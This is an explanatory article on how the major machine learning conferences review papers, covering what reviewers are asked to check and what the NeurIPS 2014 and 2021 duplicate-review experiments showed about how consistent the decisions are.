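# Peer review at machine learning conferences as a check on claims

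## How a paper is reviewed, and three questions to ask of the process

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) are held every year and are the main publication venues for machine learning, the branch of computer science behind most current AI systems. Researchers submit full papers, other researchers judge them in a process called peer review, and the organizers publish the ones they accept. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers for ICML 2026.

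In most sciences, journals handle peer review, and conferences are where researchers discuss work published elsewhere. Machine learning has journals too, but a paper in a conference's proceedings counts as the finished publication. Since 2026, ICML has let authors skip the meeting without affecting their paper's standing in the proceedings. ICML requires its reviewers to have published in suitable venues, and twelve of the fifteen it gives as examples are conferences.

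Speed is the usual explanation for reviewing papers at conferences rather than journals. A journal review can run through several rounds of revision with no fixed end, while a conference has to set its program by a certain date. ICML took in papers on 28 January 2026 and announced its decisions on 30 April, thirteen weeks later. ICML had set its deadline after ICLR's decisions, so authors rejected by ICLR could submit the same paper to ICML that January. The drawback is that a program chair must accept or reject a paper by the decision date, while a journal editor can keep sending it back until the authors have fixed a problem.

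### From submission to decision

ICML's 2026 calendar makes it possible to follow a single paper week by week. NeurIPS and ICLR differ in details, some of which matter.

Authors upload a PDF to OpenReview, which all three conferences use for reviewing. ICML allows eight pages of main text, NeurIPS and ICLR allow nine, and none of them limits the length of appendices. Authors therefore put much of their evidence, such as proofs and experimental details, in the appendix. ICLR tells authors that reviewers need not read it. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says the same of supplementary material, which is where code and data go.

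The organizers reject some papers before any reviewer gives an opinion. The grounds for this "desk rejection" are mostly formal: the authors revealed their names, exceeded the page limit, or submitted the paper to another conference at the same time. In its 2026 round, ICLR (2026) also desk-rejected every paper in which it confirmed references to nonexistent works. At NeurIPS, the chairs may desk-reject an author's paper as punishment for writing grossly negligent reviews of other people's papers. So a rejection sometimes gives no information about whether a paper's claims are sound.

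The remaining papers go to reviewers. Reviewers and area chairs, the senior reviewers in charge of individual papers, first bid by marking the papers they would like to handle. ICML combines the bids with a computed score for how well a paper matches each reviewer's expertise. The paper's area chair then checks that it has four qualified reviewers and may replace two of them.

Many of these reviewers are authors with papers in the same round. ICML requires each submission to list one qualified author as a reciprocal reviewer, who reviews other submissions in return for submitting. Papers with no qualified author are exempt. To qualify, an author needs at least the research experience of a second-year graduate student and two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. Each reviewer gets around five or six papers. Area chairs need at least the seniority of an assistant professor, or its equivalent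 in industry. The work is typically unpaid, as it was at NeurIPS in 2021, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), by that year's program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues.

Reviewers at ICML had four weeks, from 12 February to 12 March. A review consists of a written assessment and a set of numbers, including an overall score that at NeurIPS runs from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Reviewers drop out or run late, so ICML set aside another eleven days for area chairs to recruit emergency replacements. The target was for each paper to have at least three good reviews before its authors saw any.

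The authors then write a rebuttal, a reply to the reviews. ICML ran this stage from 24 March to 7 April and limited the number of exchanges. NeurIPS gives authors 10,000 characters per review and does not let them revise the paper. They may report new results, but the decision is still based on the original submission. ICLR lets authors upload revised versions during the discussion, but reviewers and area chairs may ignore revisions that differ greatly from the original. An accepted ICLR paper may therefore contain material that no reviewer read closely.

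In 2026, NeurIPS added a step in which area chairs write an initial meta-review before the authors reply, naming the objections that will decide the outcome. *Refining the Review Cycle*, a NeurIPS notice to area chairs, gives as examples a possibly incorrect proof and a missing baseline (an existing method that the authors should have compared theirs with). It describes the meta-review as in effect a promise to the authors that they need not address objections it does not list. This ought to focus the argument, but it also means that one person's view of what matters in a paper shapes the debate much earlier.

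Next the reviewers and the area chair discuss the paper where the authors cannot see. They do not have to agree. The area chair writes the meta-review, a summary with a recommendation to accept or reject, and does not simply average the scores. ICLR describes the task as weighing the reviews, the authors' response, the discussion and the area chair's own assessment of the paper. At NeurIPS, an area chair who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers must write a justification as thorough as a full review. In their notice on the new meta-reviews, the organizers say that area chairs' judgment "largely determines our program".

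Some area chairs are stricter than others, so senior area chairs go through their recommendations with them to hold similar papers to similar standards, a process the conferences call calibration. At ICML, each senior area chair looks after about seven area chairs and spends several days in April on this. Senior area chairs then take the borderline papers, and any paper where the area chair went against the reviewers, to the program chairs, the handful of people who run that year's program. ICML directs senior area chairs to the reviews and meta-reviews rather than to the papers. Usually, then, only about five people are responsible for knowing what is in a paper, namely its three or four reviewers and its area chair.

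From here on, "committee" means the reviewers, area chair and senior area chair who handle one paper, a usage taken from Beygelzimer and colleagues.

### Who knows whose name, and who can read the reviews

All three conferences use double-blind review, in which reviewers and authors do not know each other's identities. At ICML, the area chair does not know who the authors are either. The aim is to keep a famous name or laboratory from influencing the decision.

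Reviewers can sometimes tell who wrote a paper despite double-blind review. Authors may post their papers online under their own names before or during review, and many reviewers will have seen a paper before they are assigned it. The conferences tell reviewers not to look for authors' identities, but ICML concedes that it cannot enforce this. Double-blind review at these conferences therefore depends largely on reviewers choosing to follow the rule.

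Anonymity also protects reviewers from authors. Midway through the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited OpenReview's programming interface to collect the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions, then released them. ICLR immediately began receiving reports of threats, harassment and attempts at collusion, and some reviewers felt pressure to change their scores.

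Conferences differ in how much of the review record they make public. ICLR is the most open. It posts reviews while the discussion is still going on, and anyone with an account can join in, under their own name unless they are an author, a reviewer or an organizer. After the decisions, it reveals who wrote each submission, including the rejected and withdrawn ones. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but those of rejected papers only if their authors opt in. ICML adopted the same rule in 2025, and in 2026 it began to publish the originally submitted version of each accepted paper next to the final one, so that readers can see what changed. None of the three conferences reveals reviewers' names. Anyone studying how reviewers treat rejected papers has to rely mostly on ICLR.

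### Reliability, validity and scope

People well outside the field treat acceptance at these conferences as a sign of credibility. In a post on ICLR's submission rules, the chairs of its 2027 conference say that one purpose of review is to tell people which research is credible when they cannot assess it themselves but must make policy, business or personal decisions that depend on it. When two researchers disagree in public about what AI will do, an outsider may well side with the one who has the NeurIPS papers.

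Whether that is reasonable depends on three separate properties of the process. Reliability is how often a second, independent committee would reach the same verdict on the same paper. Validity is how well verdicts reflect what they are meant to judge, above all whether the paper's claims are correct. Scope is which of those claims the reviewers examined.

Reliability is the easiest of these to measure, since the organizers can give the same paper to two committees and compare their decisions. NeurIPS did this with a random sample of submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. However, a reliable process is not necessarily valid. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who chaired the NeurIPS program in 2014 and designed the first experiment, illustrate this in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* with two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. The committees would agree with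 each other, but their decisions would not be correct.

Two committees can agree on a verdict and both be wrong, so their rate of disagreement sets only a lower and an upper limit on their average error rate. Suppose that each paper has one right verdict, and that two committees judge the same 100 papers and disagree on 10. Exactly one committee is wrong on each of those 10 papers, so at least 10 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, an average error rate of at least 5%. On the other 90 papers, the committees could both be right every time or both be wrong every time, so the average error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. In general, if the committees disagree on a share *d* of the papers, their average error rate is between *d*/2 and 1 − *d*/2.

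Reviewers at NeurIPS don't count references, but subtler shared habits would have the same effect. The NeurIPS handbook warns area chairs that reviewers often treat unfashionable subjects unfairly, which favors mainstream approaches. If most reviewers share that bias, two committees will reject the same unfashionable paper, and their agreement will count as a success in an experiment that compares them. Cortes and Lawrence argue that where errors are unavoidable, some inconsistency may be welcome, because it keeps one type of paper from being rejected every time.

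The argument rests on a doubtful assumption, that each paper has one right verdict. ICLR's chairs say that review judges a paper on two independent axes, correctness and significance. Correctness is whether convincing evidence accompanies the main claims, which they call mostly objective though sometimes hugely laborious to verify. Significance is whether the finding is new, unexpected and important, which they call entirely subjective. Two committees can agree that a theorem is true but disagree about whether it matters. That disagreement would lower the measured reliability of the process, even though neither committee was wrong about the theorem. So a low reliability figure does not by itself show that reviewers are bad at catching false claims. To show that, one would have to know what the reviewers disagreed about or compare their verdicts with an outside standard. Such standards are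 scarce. Cortes and Lawrence note that nobody has a true list of the papers that should have been accepted, so they use later citations instead.

Scope gets less attention than the other two questions, and it may matter most to an outsider. A verdict covers a whole paper, but a paper makes dozens of claims, and reviewers do not weigh them equally. Suppose a paper presents a new way to train language models and reports that it beats older methods on standard tests. Its introduction also claims that such systems will soon escape human control, or that they never could. The reviewers check the experiments, ask for one more comparison and recommend acceptance. Other committees might all make the same decision and be right about the training method. The claim about human control would still appear in a peer-reviewed paper, although no reviewer had a reason to test it.

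Readers can sometimes check whether reviewers examined a particular claim, because all three conferences now publish the reviews of accepted papers. If a reviewer challenged the claim and the authors answered, the exchange will usually be in the published record. If nobody mentions the claim, that is only weak evidence that it went unexamined, because the discussion among reviewers and area chairs isn't published and a reviewer may have read the claim and found nothing to object to. Even so, the reader then has little ground for saying that the claim passed review.

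## What reviewers are asked to judge, and what they write about

All three conferences publish instructions for their reviewers. These are good evidence of what reviews are meant to cover, because they contain the questions put to every reviewer, though a reviewer can still answer carelessly. Cortes and Lawrence reprinted the 2014 NeurIPS instructions, and Beygelzimer and colleagues reprinted the 2021 form, so a reader can follow the questions at NeurIPS over twelve years.

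### Four criteria and an overall score

NeurIPS reviewers have judged papers on quality, clarity, originality and significance since at least 2014. Quality means that the paper is technically sound and that its analysis or experiments support its claims. Clarity means that readers can follow the paper, ideally well enough for an expert to reproduce the results. Originality is what the work adds to earlier research, and significance is whether the results matter and others are likely to build on them. ICML has nearly the same list, but calls quality "soundness" and clarity "presentation". ICLR instead asks reviewers what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the paper supports its claims, and what new knowledge it contributes.

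Correctness therefore falls under one of the four headings. ICML warns reviewers that checking whether a paper has substantiated its contributions is often the most time-consuming part of reviewing. But it also directs them to "central claims" and to problems that are critical to the main contributions, and these usually don't include a sweeping sentence in the introduction.

The wording of the criteria has shifted a little. In 2014, reviewers judging significance had to consider whether a paper advanced the "state of the art", meaning the best results so far. Under NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), they consider whether it advances understanding or knowledge. ICLR tells reviewers that failing to beat the best existing results is not in itself a reason to reject a paper, which suggests that some reviewers treat it as one. The 2014 reviewers also had to consider whether a submission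 was a complete piece of work or "merely a position paper". NeurIPS now has a separate track for position papers, with its own form.

The overall score used to combine different judgments. On the ten-point scale NeurIPS used in 2014, a 10 meant that the paper was seminal and that the reviewer would consider giving up reviewing for the conference if it rejected the paper. A 1 meant that the paper was trivial, wrong or already known, and an area chair could not tell from the score which of these the reviewer had in mind. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that reviewers weighted the four criteria differently when combining them into one number, and that this explained some of the disagreement between reviewers. They proposed scoring the criteria separately.

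NeurIPS reviewers still gave a single rating in 2021, but by 2025 they were also scoring each criterion from 1 to 4. ICML reviewers do the same, and ICLR reviewers score soundness, presentation and contribution separately. NeurIPS and ICML still ask for an overall score, now on a six-point scale. On the current NeurIPS form, the descriptions of a 3, a 4 and a 5 all start with a "technically solid paper" and differ in how thorough the evaluation is and how much the work might matter. A paper with technical flaws gets a 2, and the examples for a 1 are well-known results and unaddressed ethical problems, so taken literally, the form scores a correct but well-known result below a flawed one.

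Reviewers probably don't take the scale that literally, but soundness is mainly an entry requirement here, and reviewers rank the papers that meet it largely on other grounds. This is a reasonable way to fill a conference program, but a paper's high score may reflect the importance of its topic more than the strength of its evidence.

ICML explicitly asks reviewers to judge a paper's soundness separately from how exciting it is. A modest paper can be fully sound, and an exciting one has to meet the same standard. Reviewers who rate soundness "fair" or "poor" must give written reasons, but those who choose "good" or "excellent" need not. This rule protects authors from unexplained criticism, but it also makes a favorable rating less work than an unfavorable one for a reviewer who has not checked much.

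### What reviewers declare about their own checking

Reviewers also rate their confidence in their assessment from 1 to 5. Those who choose 3 declare that they are "fairly confident" but have not carefully checked the mathematics and other details, as was already the case in 2014. By 2021, choosing 1 or 2 also meant declaring that these details had not been carefully checked, and it still does at NeurIPS and ICML. Reviewers who choose 4 don't declare whether they checked the details, and only those who choose 5 declare that they checked them carefully.

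A paper can be accepted on the recommendation of three fairly confident reviewers, none of whom claims to have checked the proofs carefully. Neither NeurIPS nor ICML sets a minimum confidence score on its review form. NeurIPS tells area chairs to judge the review itself and pay less attention to the confidence score, which may be "more a measure of personality".

Reviewers' confidence may also depend on how well a paper is written. Cortes and Lawrence compared the confidence scores that two separate committees gave the same papers in 2014 and found a correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Reviewers' temperament and expertise alone would give the two committees little reason to feel confident about the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence speculate that clear writing makes reviewers more confident. Subject matter could have a similar effect, since some topics have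 more experts than others. Either way, a high confidence score is weak evidence that anyone checked the details.

Much of the material that would need checking, including many proofs, is in appendices, which ICLR reviewers are allowed to skip. In its 2025 guidelines, NeurIPS let reviewers decide whether to look at anything beyond the nine pages of main text, even if it was in the same PDF. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but does not require it. It warns reviewers that submitted code could contain security vulnerabilities and advises them to run it in an isolated environment. Neither NeurIPS nor ICML asks reviewers on its review form whether they ran the code.

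For one year, ICML collected much better information about what reviewers had checked. On its 2025 form, ICML asked reviewers whether they had checked any proofs, experimental designs and analyses, or supplementary material, and if so, which. Reviewers also had to name any claims that lacked clear and convincing support. ICML publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so a reader who doubts a theorem in one of that year's papers can look up whether any reviewer reported checking its proof.

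ICML's 2026 form no longer asks reviewers which parts of a paper they checked, though ICML still advises them to verify proofs and make sure that the experiments test the stated hypotheses. NeurIPS has also dropped a question about reviewers' work. In 2021 its reviewers had to enter the number of hours they had spent on each paper, but the 2025 and 2026 forms have no such field.

### Checklists, limitations and societal impact

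NeurIPS authors have had to complete a checklist since 2021. In that year's version, which Beygelzimer and colleagues filled in for their own report, authors first state whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. They also state whether they have described limitations and possible harms, listed all their assumptions, included complete proofs, provided code and data, and reported error bars, which show how much a result varies when the experiment is repeated.

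The checklist's opening question should catch claims that go beyond a paper's evidence, but authors answer it themselves. NeurIPS invites reviewers to use the checklist but does not oblige them to verify the answers, and it tells them that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection. There are good reasons for this leniency. Beygelzimer and colleagues had to answer "no" on sharing their data because it identified people. If "no" counted against authors, more of them would be tempted to write "yes". So the checklist mostly produces disclosures, which are useful to a reader who follows them up. ICLR asks for less. In its 2027 author guidelines, it recommends a statement on ethics and another on reproducibility but requires neither.

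The 2014 instructions, as Cortes and Lawrence summarize them, contain no questions about harm. In 2021 NeurIPS had a compulsory field on limitations and societal impact, and NeurIPS and ICML reviewers still have to say whether the authors have addressed these adequately. If they have, the reviewer only has to enter "yes". Both conferences ask reviewers to reward authors for being open about weaknesses and possible harms. In 2026 NeurIPS changed the wording of its question from "potential negative societal impact" to the broader "implications", although the guidance beneath it still mentions negative impact.

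This field offers less scrutiny of claims about catastrophic risk than its name suggests. The reviewer judges whether the authors have adequately discussed the effects of their own work. Suppose one paper warns that its training method could help AI systems evade human oversight, and another paper on a similar method dismisses the possibility in two sentences. A reviewer could enter "yes" for both without checking which is right.

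Reviewers can also flag a paper for ethics review, and at NeurIPS the possible grounds include safety and security. Ethics reviewers then comment on the paper but cannot reject it themselves. They mainly check whether the research complies with the conference's code of ethics, for instance on consent, privacy or foreseeable misuse. Reviewers are unsure which papers to flag, and in the 2021 experiment the two committees mostly flagged different ones.

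### Contribution types at NeurIPS

For its 2026 round, NeurIPS (2026) asked main-track authors to assign their paper to one of five contribution types. Most papers should fall under "General". The others are "Theory", "Use-Inspired" for work designed around a real application, "Concept & Feasibility" for ambitious early ideas, and "Negative Results". All five share one review form, but reviewers interpret its four criteria differently for each type. Neither authors nor reviewers can change the type after submission, so authors decide which standard their paper is judged by.

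NeurIPS's reviewer instructions stress the correctness of claims most directly for theory papers, where it is the primary criterion. Reviewers should examine the core arguments closely enough to be highly confident in the results, but they need not verify every line of a proof. They should not mark a theory paper down for having no experiments.

"Concept & Feasibility" matters more for scope, because these papers may present ideas too large for a single paper to validate. Their claims still need strong support, which can come from a mixture of experiments, analysis and conceptual argument. One example NeurIPS gives is the 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new design for neural networks. The paper reported promising results on tasks built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and did not try to explore everything the design might do.

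As that example shows, the field published such papers long before the category existed. Naming the category is arguably more honest, since everyone involved now knows that the promised results go beyond what was tested. But a reviewer who recommends such a paper is partly endorsing a forecast. Acceptance means that reviewers found the idea plausible and exciting enough to publish before anyone knows whether it works at scale.

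The "Negative Results" type is a separate category for skeptical work. Authors must support a negative result with deeper analysis, not just report that an experiment failed, and the result must contradict something that many people believe. NeurIPS cites "Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" (2016), which argued that the usual explanations for why models perform well on new data could not account for neural networks. A team that only reran someone else's experiment and got a worse number would probably struggle to qualify.

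### What the organizers think review is for

The chairs of ICLR 2027 list four functions of peer review in their post on submission rules. The most important, they say, is deciding which findings deserve wide attention when nobody can read everything. Review should also improve the work, because authors prepare more carefully when they expect criticism and reviewers point out what is missing. It communicates credibility to non-experts and helps institutions distribute jobs, tenure, grants and computing power.

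An official deciding whether to believe a paper mostly needs to know if it is correct. A researcher with time to read ten papers this month may care more about significance, since a correct but trivial result is not worth the time. Both rely on the same accept-or-reject decision. The chairs describe research communities as defined by their collective taste in problems, so an outsider who relies on acceptance relies partly on that taste.

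The chairs also define correctness narrowly, as convincing evidence for the main claims rather than the truth of those claims. Reviewers can assess the evidence by reading the paper, but finding out whether a claim is true may take a new experiment. Convincing evidence and truth usually go together, but an honest team with a hidden bug in its code can present convincing evidence for a false claim.

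Conferences could review for correctness alone. Beygelzimer and colleagues raise this option and cite the journal *PLOS One* as a model, since its reviewers assess whether work is technically sound and not how important it seems. Beygelzimer and colleagues also see value in the present system and leave the question open. If conferences reviewed only for correctness, acceptance would be less of a distinction but easier for a non-expert to interpret.

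Without that, the separate scores are a partial remedy, because anyone can read the published reviews of an accepted ICML paper and see how reviewers rated its soundness apart from its significance.

### Inside two model reviews

ICLR's 2026 guide for reviewers includes two reviews from earlier conferences as examples of good reviewing. Both are of papers on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The reviews show what reviewers write about when they take the task seriously, but because the organizers chose them for their quality, they cannot show how often ordinary reviewers discuss soundness or novelty.

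The favorable review is mostly about theory and experiments. One theorem seems to have appeared in earlier work, and the reviewer asks what is new. The reviewer is also concerned that an assumption might restrict the method to simple cases. After following a proof as far as page 18, well beyond the reading that ICLR requires, the reviewer cannot verify one step. The reviewer makes four requests about the experiments, including one to show how a key setting affects performance and another to discuss how much computation the method needs. The reviewer still leans toward acceptance and offers to raise the score if the authors can clarify these points.

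The unfavorable review is harsher and more detailed. The reviewer complains that the paper never demonstrates the problem it sets out to solve and that most of its results are not statistically significant. The reviewer asks eleven numbered questions about gaps in the description of the experiments and makes eleven more points about imprecise passages, calling one an "over-claim" that the results do not support. This narrow claim concerns how well one algorithm keeps certain values apart compared with another. The reviewer then adds fourteen smaller suggestions that did not affect the score.

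This reviewer dismisses a paper that the authors rely on, partly because ICLR rejected it in 2018 and its reviewers found serious problems. So reviewers sometimes use earlier verdicts as evidence, as outsiders do.

Both reviewers do well at questioning whether the paper's reported results support its technical claims. Neither mentions running any code or discusses effects on society, although algorithms tested on a simulated pendulum or the video game Pong may have few societal effects to discuss.

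NeurIPS asks reviewers to comment thoroughly on technical content instead of just organization and grammar, and to provide references when they call a paper unoriginal, which suggests that less careful reviewers don't always do so. Even diligent reviewers miss problems. In the 2021 experiment, one committee sometimes found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had overlooked.

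The table below sorts the possible checks by what the conferences' current instructions require. "Normally" means that the organizers expect reviewers to assess the item, though reviewers may not do so carefully.

| Possible check | Do reviewers make it? | Basis in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether reported results support the main claims | Normally | Central to quality or soundness |
| Whether the experimental design, as described, is appropriate | Normally | Part of quality or soundness |
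| Novelty and comparison with earlier work | Normally | Part of originality and significance |
| Clarity of the writing | Normally | Separate score at all three conferences |
| Details of proofs | Sometimes | Only the top confidence level includes a statement of careful checking |
| Appendices and supplementary files | Sometimes | Optional reading |
| Whether the authors' account of societal impact is accurate | Sometimes | Reviewers judge whether the discussion is adequate, and "yes" is a complete answer |
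| Rerunning the code | Not asked for | Reviewers may run it, with security precautions |
| Inspecting the underlying data | Not asked for | Data belong to the optional supplementary files |
| Testing whether results hold beyond the reported experiments | Not asked for | Reviewers estimate likely impact from the paper itself |

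## Two committees, one paper: the NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021

Review forms show what the organizers want reviewers to examine, but not whether a different group of reviewers would reach the same decision. NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and 2021, using about a tenth of its submissions each time.

### How the organizers set up the two trials

In 2014 the conference, then abbreviated NIPS, received 1,678 submissions. Cortes and Lawrence chose 170 of them at random and divided the program committee into two halves, each of which reviewed all 170. The full committee had 1,474 reviewers and 92 area chairs, according to Lawrence's slides, *A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*. The organizers assigned reviewers to a half at random but divided the area chairs by hand, so that both halves would cover the same range of expertise. Four papers dropped out, leaving 166.

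Beygelzimer and colleagues used a more flexible design in 2021, when NeurIPS had 9,122 submissions. They too drew 10% of the papers at random. They assigned each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split this group at random between two copies of the paper. The copies also had different senior area chairs. Each duplicated paper therefore had its own pair of committees, rather than the conference being divided into two fixed halves. Some papers left the process early, and 882 duplicated papers were still under review when authors received their first reviews. The 2021 percentages below are based on those 882.

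In 2014, area chairs could tell which papers were duplicates, although reviewers could not, and Cortes and Lawrence concede that the chairs may have slightly favored them. The two halves of the committee accepted about 25.6% of the duplicated papers, against 23.1% for the rest of the conference, a gap small enough to be chance. In 2021, the organizers told neither reviewers nor chairs which papers were duplicates, and they gave the copies identification numbers from withdrawn submissions so that nobody could spot them by their numbering. The organizers had to tell authors, who received two sets of reviews and had to answer each separately. Authors learned of the experiment a day before the reviews arrived and had to keep it confidential.

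The organizers let a duplicated paper into the conference if either committee accepted it. In 2021 they made an exception for papers in which the other committee had found a "fatal flaw". Their email to authors gave the example of "an error in a major result that cannot easily be fixed", and the program chairs made the final decision. Beygelzimer and colleagues write that the same exception applied in 2014, although Cortes and Lawrence mention only that one acceptance was enough. The exception was also useful because it required someone to decide which committee was right when one accepted a paper and the other considered it fatally flawed.

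### Two percentages from one table

Most of the duplicated papers got the same answer twice, and usually that answer was no.

| Outcome | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| One accepted, the other rejected | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew the paper after the first reviews | not in the total | 118 |
| Total | 166 | 882 |

The disagreement rate, the share of all duplicated papers on which the two committees made different decisions, was 25.9% in 2014 (43 of 166) and 23.0% in 2021 (203 of 882). Cortes and Lawrence give 25.0% in their main text, but the correct figure is the 0.259 in their appendix.

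Two committees would agree on many papers even if both decided by lottery. Suppose each committee accepts each paper with probability *p*, regardless of its content. The chance that the first accepts and the second rejects is *p*(1 − *p*), and the reverse is equally likely, so the committees would split on a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the papers. In 2021 one set of committees accepted 206 papers and the other 195, an average acceptance rate of 22.7%. At that rate, lotteries would split on 35.1% of papers. The committees actually split on 23.0%, which is about 35% lower, or roughly a third of the way from a lottery to perfect agreement.

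The flip rate is the probability that a second committee would have rejected a paper that the first accepted. The two committees accepted papers 401 times in 2021 (206 plus 195), and in 203 of those cases the other committee rejected the same paper, so the flip rate was 50.6%. In a lottery it would be 1 − *p*, or 77.3%. By this measure too, the committees did about 35% better than chance.

The 23% and 51% figures are both calculated from the 203 papers on which the committees disagreed, but with different denominators. The disagreement rate divides by all duplicated submissions, including the many that neither committee accepted. If 1,000 papers that every committee would reject were added, the disagreement rate would fall from 23% to under 11%, but the flip rate would still be 51% and the list of accepted papers would be just as unpredictable. The flip rate equals the disagreement rate divided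 by 2*p*, where *p* is the acceptance rate, so it is larger whenever a conference accepts fewer than half of its submissions.

Rejections were more repeatable than acceptances. When one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it only 14.9% of the time in 2021 and 17.5% of the time in 2014. But this comparison slightly overstates the committees' consistency, because so few papers could be accepted that random selection would have rejected 77% of the rejected papers a second time.

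### How Price and Langford read the 2014 result

Before they saw the 2014 outcome, Cortes predicted a disagreement rate of 25% and Lawrence predicted 20%. The median forecast on SciCast, George Mason University's forecasting platform, was around 30%. The actual rate, 25.9%, was within the range of these predictions.

Price (2014), in *the nips experiment*, objected within days that most people had misunderstood the number. Price, a theoretical computer scientist, didn't have the full table, but he knew that the committees had disagreed on 43 papers and that each aimed to accept 22.5%, which would mean 37 or 38 papers. If the 43 were divided about evenly, each committee had accepted 21 or 22 papers that the other rejected, or about 57% of the papers it accepted. Price gave a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 75% and reported that people had generally expected about 30%. *The NIPS Experiment*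 (2014), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, repeated his reconstruction, with about 16 papers that both committees accepted and 107 that both rejected.

Langford (2015), who had helped run ICML in 2012, also thought that 26% understated the result. In *The NIPS experiment*, he called the flip rate "arbitrariness" and put it at about 60%, much closer to the 78% expected from pure chance than to zero. He did not conclude that the process was unfair, since a lottery is fair in its own way, but he thought the figure gave new authors a reason not to take rejection too hard.

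Both estimates were somewhat too high. The committees had accepted 43 and 44 of the duplicated papers, more than their target, and 22 papers were accepted by both. The other committee had therefore rejected the paper in 43 of the 87 acceptances, a flip rate of 49.4%. Price wrote that "most papers at NIPS would be rejected" on a second try, but the correct figure was about half. His main point still holds, because about half is far more than people had expected.

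The 2014 figure is also imprecise, since each committee accepted only about forty papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimated the uncertainty for accept precision, the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other also accepts. They give a range of 38% to 62% in one passage and 38% to 64% in another, which puts the flip rate between about 36% and 62%. This range is wide, but it excludes both a lottery and the 30% that Price's acquaintances had in mind. A similar calculation for 2021, when 401 papers were accepted, gives a flip rate of roughly 45% to 57%.

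Submissions to NeurIPS had grown more than fivefold between the two experiments, and many researchers believed that reviewing had become noisier. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence of that. There is also no good evidence that it became less noisy, although the disagreement rate fell from 25.9% to 23.0%. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, gives 95% intervals of 19.2% to 32.6% for 2014 and 20.2% to 25.8% for 2021, so the 2021 interval lies entirely within the 2014 one. Part of the fall also comes from how Beygelzimer and colleagues treat the 118 papers that authors withdrew in 2021 after seeing their reviews. They count these as agreement, which is reasonable because authors mostly withdraw papers that are heading for rejection. Without them, the 2021 disagreement rate would be 203 out of 764, or 26.6%, slightly above the 2014 figure. The flip rate would stay the same, because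 neither committee accepted those papers.

### How much of the process is a coin toss

Price suggested a simple model in which each committee reliably rejects the weaker half of the submissions and tosses a coin for each of the others. Of the 166 papers in 2014, 83 would then get two coin tosses. Both committees would accept about 21 of these and split on about 42. They would both reject about 104 papers, made up of the 83 weak ones and about 21 of the others. The actual numbers were 22, 43 and 101. Price had incomplete figures, so he could not have known that the match was this close.

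François (2015), in *Arbitrariness of peer review*, turned this into a statistical model that doesn't fix the size of the weak group or the odds of the coin in advance. If a share *x* of submissions meets basic standards and committees accept each of those with probability *y*, the acceptance rate is *xy* and the flip rate is 1 − *y*. From the early figures, a flip rate of 60% and an acceptance rate of 22.5%, François estimated that 56% of submissions met the standard, with a 95% interval of 34% to 83%. Under this model, the conference could remove most of the arbitrariness by accepting every paper that meets the standard.

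The 2021 data allow a rough test of that advice. Area chairs had marked some rejected papers as ones they would be willing to accept. Accepting all of these would have raised the acceptance rate to 34.4%. François's model, fitted to the 2021 results, puts 46% of submissions above the bar and predicts that the flip rate would drop to about 25% at that acceptance rate, but Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that it would be 42.7%. The two area chairs handling each additional paper often disagreed about it too, so there doesn't seem to be a clear line between papers that everyone rejects and papers that go to the coin toss.

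They ran the same calculation for stricter standards. NeurIPS accepted 2,334 papers in 2021 and chose 55 of them for full talks ("orals") and 260 for short talks ("spotlights"). The rest had only a poster.

| Papers that count as accepted | Acceptance rate | Disagreement rate | Flip rate | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 88.9% | 8% |
| All except posters that area chairs were willing to reject | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63.2% | 25% |
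| All acceptances | 22.7% | 23.0% | 50.6% | 35% |
| All, plus rejections that area chairs were willing to accept | 34.4% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

Beygelzimer and colleagues report a disagreement rate of 5.8% for orals and spotlights, but their detailed results show disagreement on 48 of 882 papers, or 5.4%. Only the lower figure fits the 8% improvement they report.

A more selective conference would be more arbitrary, at least with this way of reviewing. This is partly arithmetic, since, as Langford had pointed out, if a conference accepted a single paper, a second committee would almost certainly choose a different one. But the improvement over chance also shrinks as a conference gets more selective, and arithmetic doesn't explain that. In the most selective category, talks, one set of committees picked 29 papers and the other picked 25, with only 3 in common.

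These distinctions also did little to predict whether a second committee would accept a paper at all. In their first report on the results, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, Beygelzimer and colleagues note that each committee rejected more than half of the other's spotlights (13 of 25 and 13 of 23). All six orals were accepted as posters by the other committee. Overall, the other committee rejected 26 of the 54 orals and spotlights (48%), compared with 177 of 347 ordinary posters (51%). The numbers are small, but they give no sign that papers chosen for a talk were much more likely than the rest to be accepted again. Area chairs and program chairs choose talks partly for their interest to a broad audience, and Beygelzimer and colleagues think this may be more subjective than scoring a paper.

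### Were most of the splits close calls?

For papers near the acceptance line, either decision is defensible. If nearly all 203 papers on which the committees disagreed in 2021 were close to that line, the 51% flip rate would be much less worrying.

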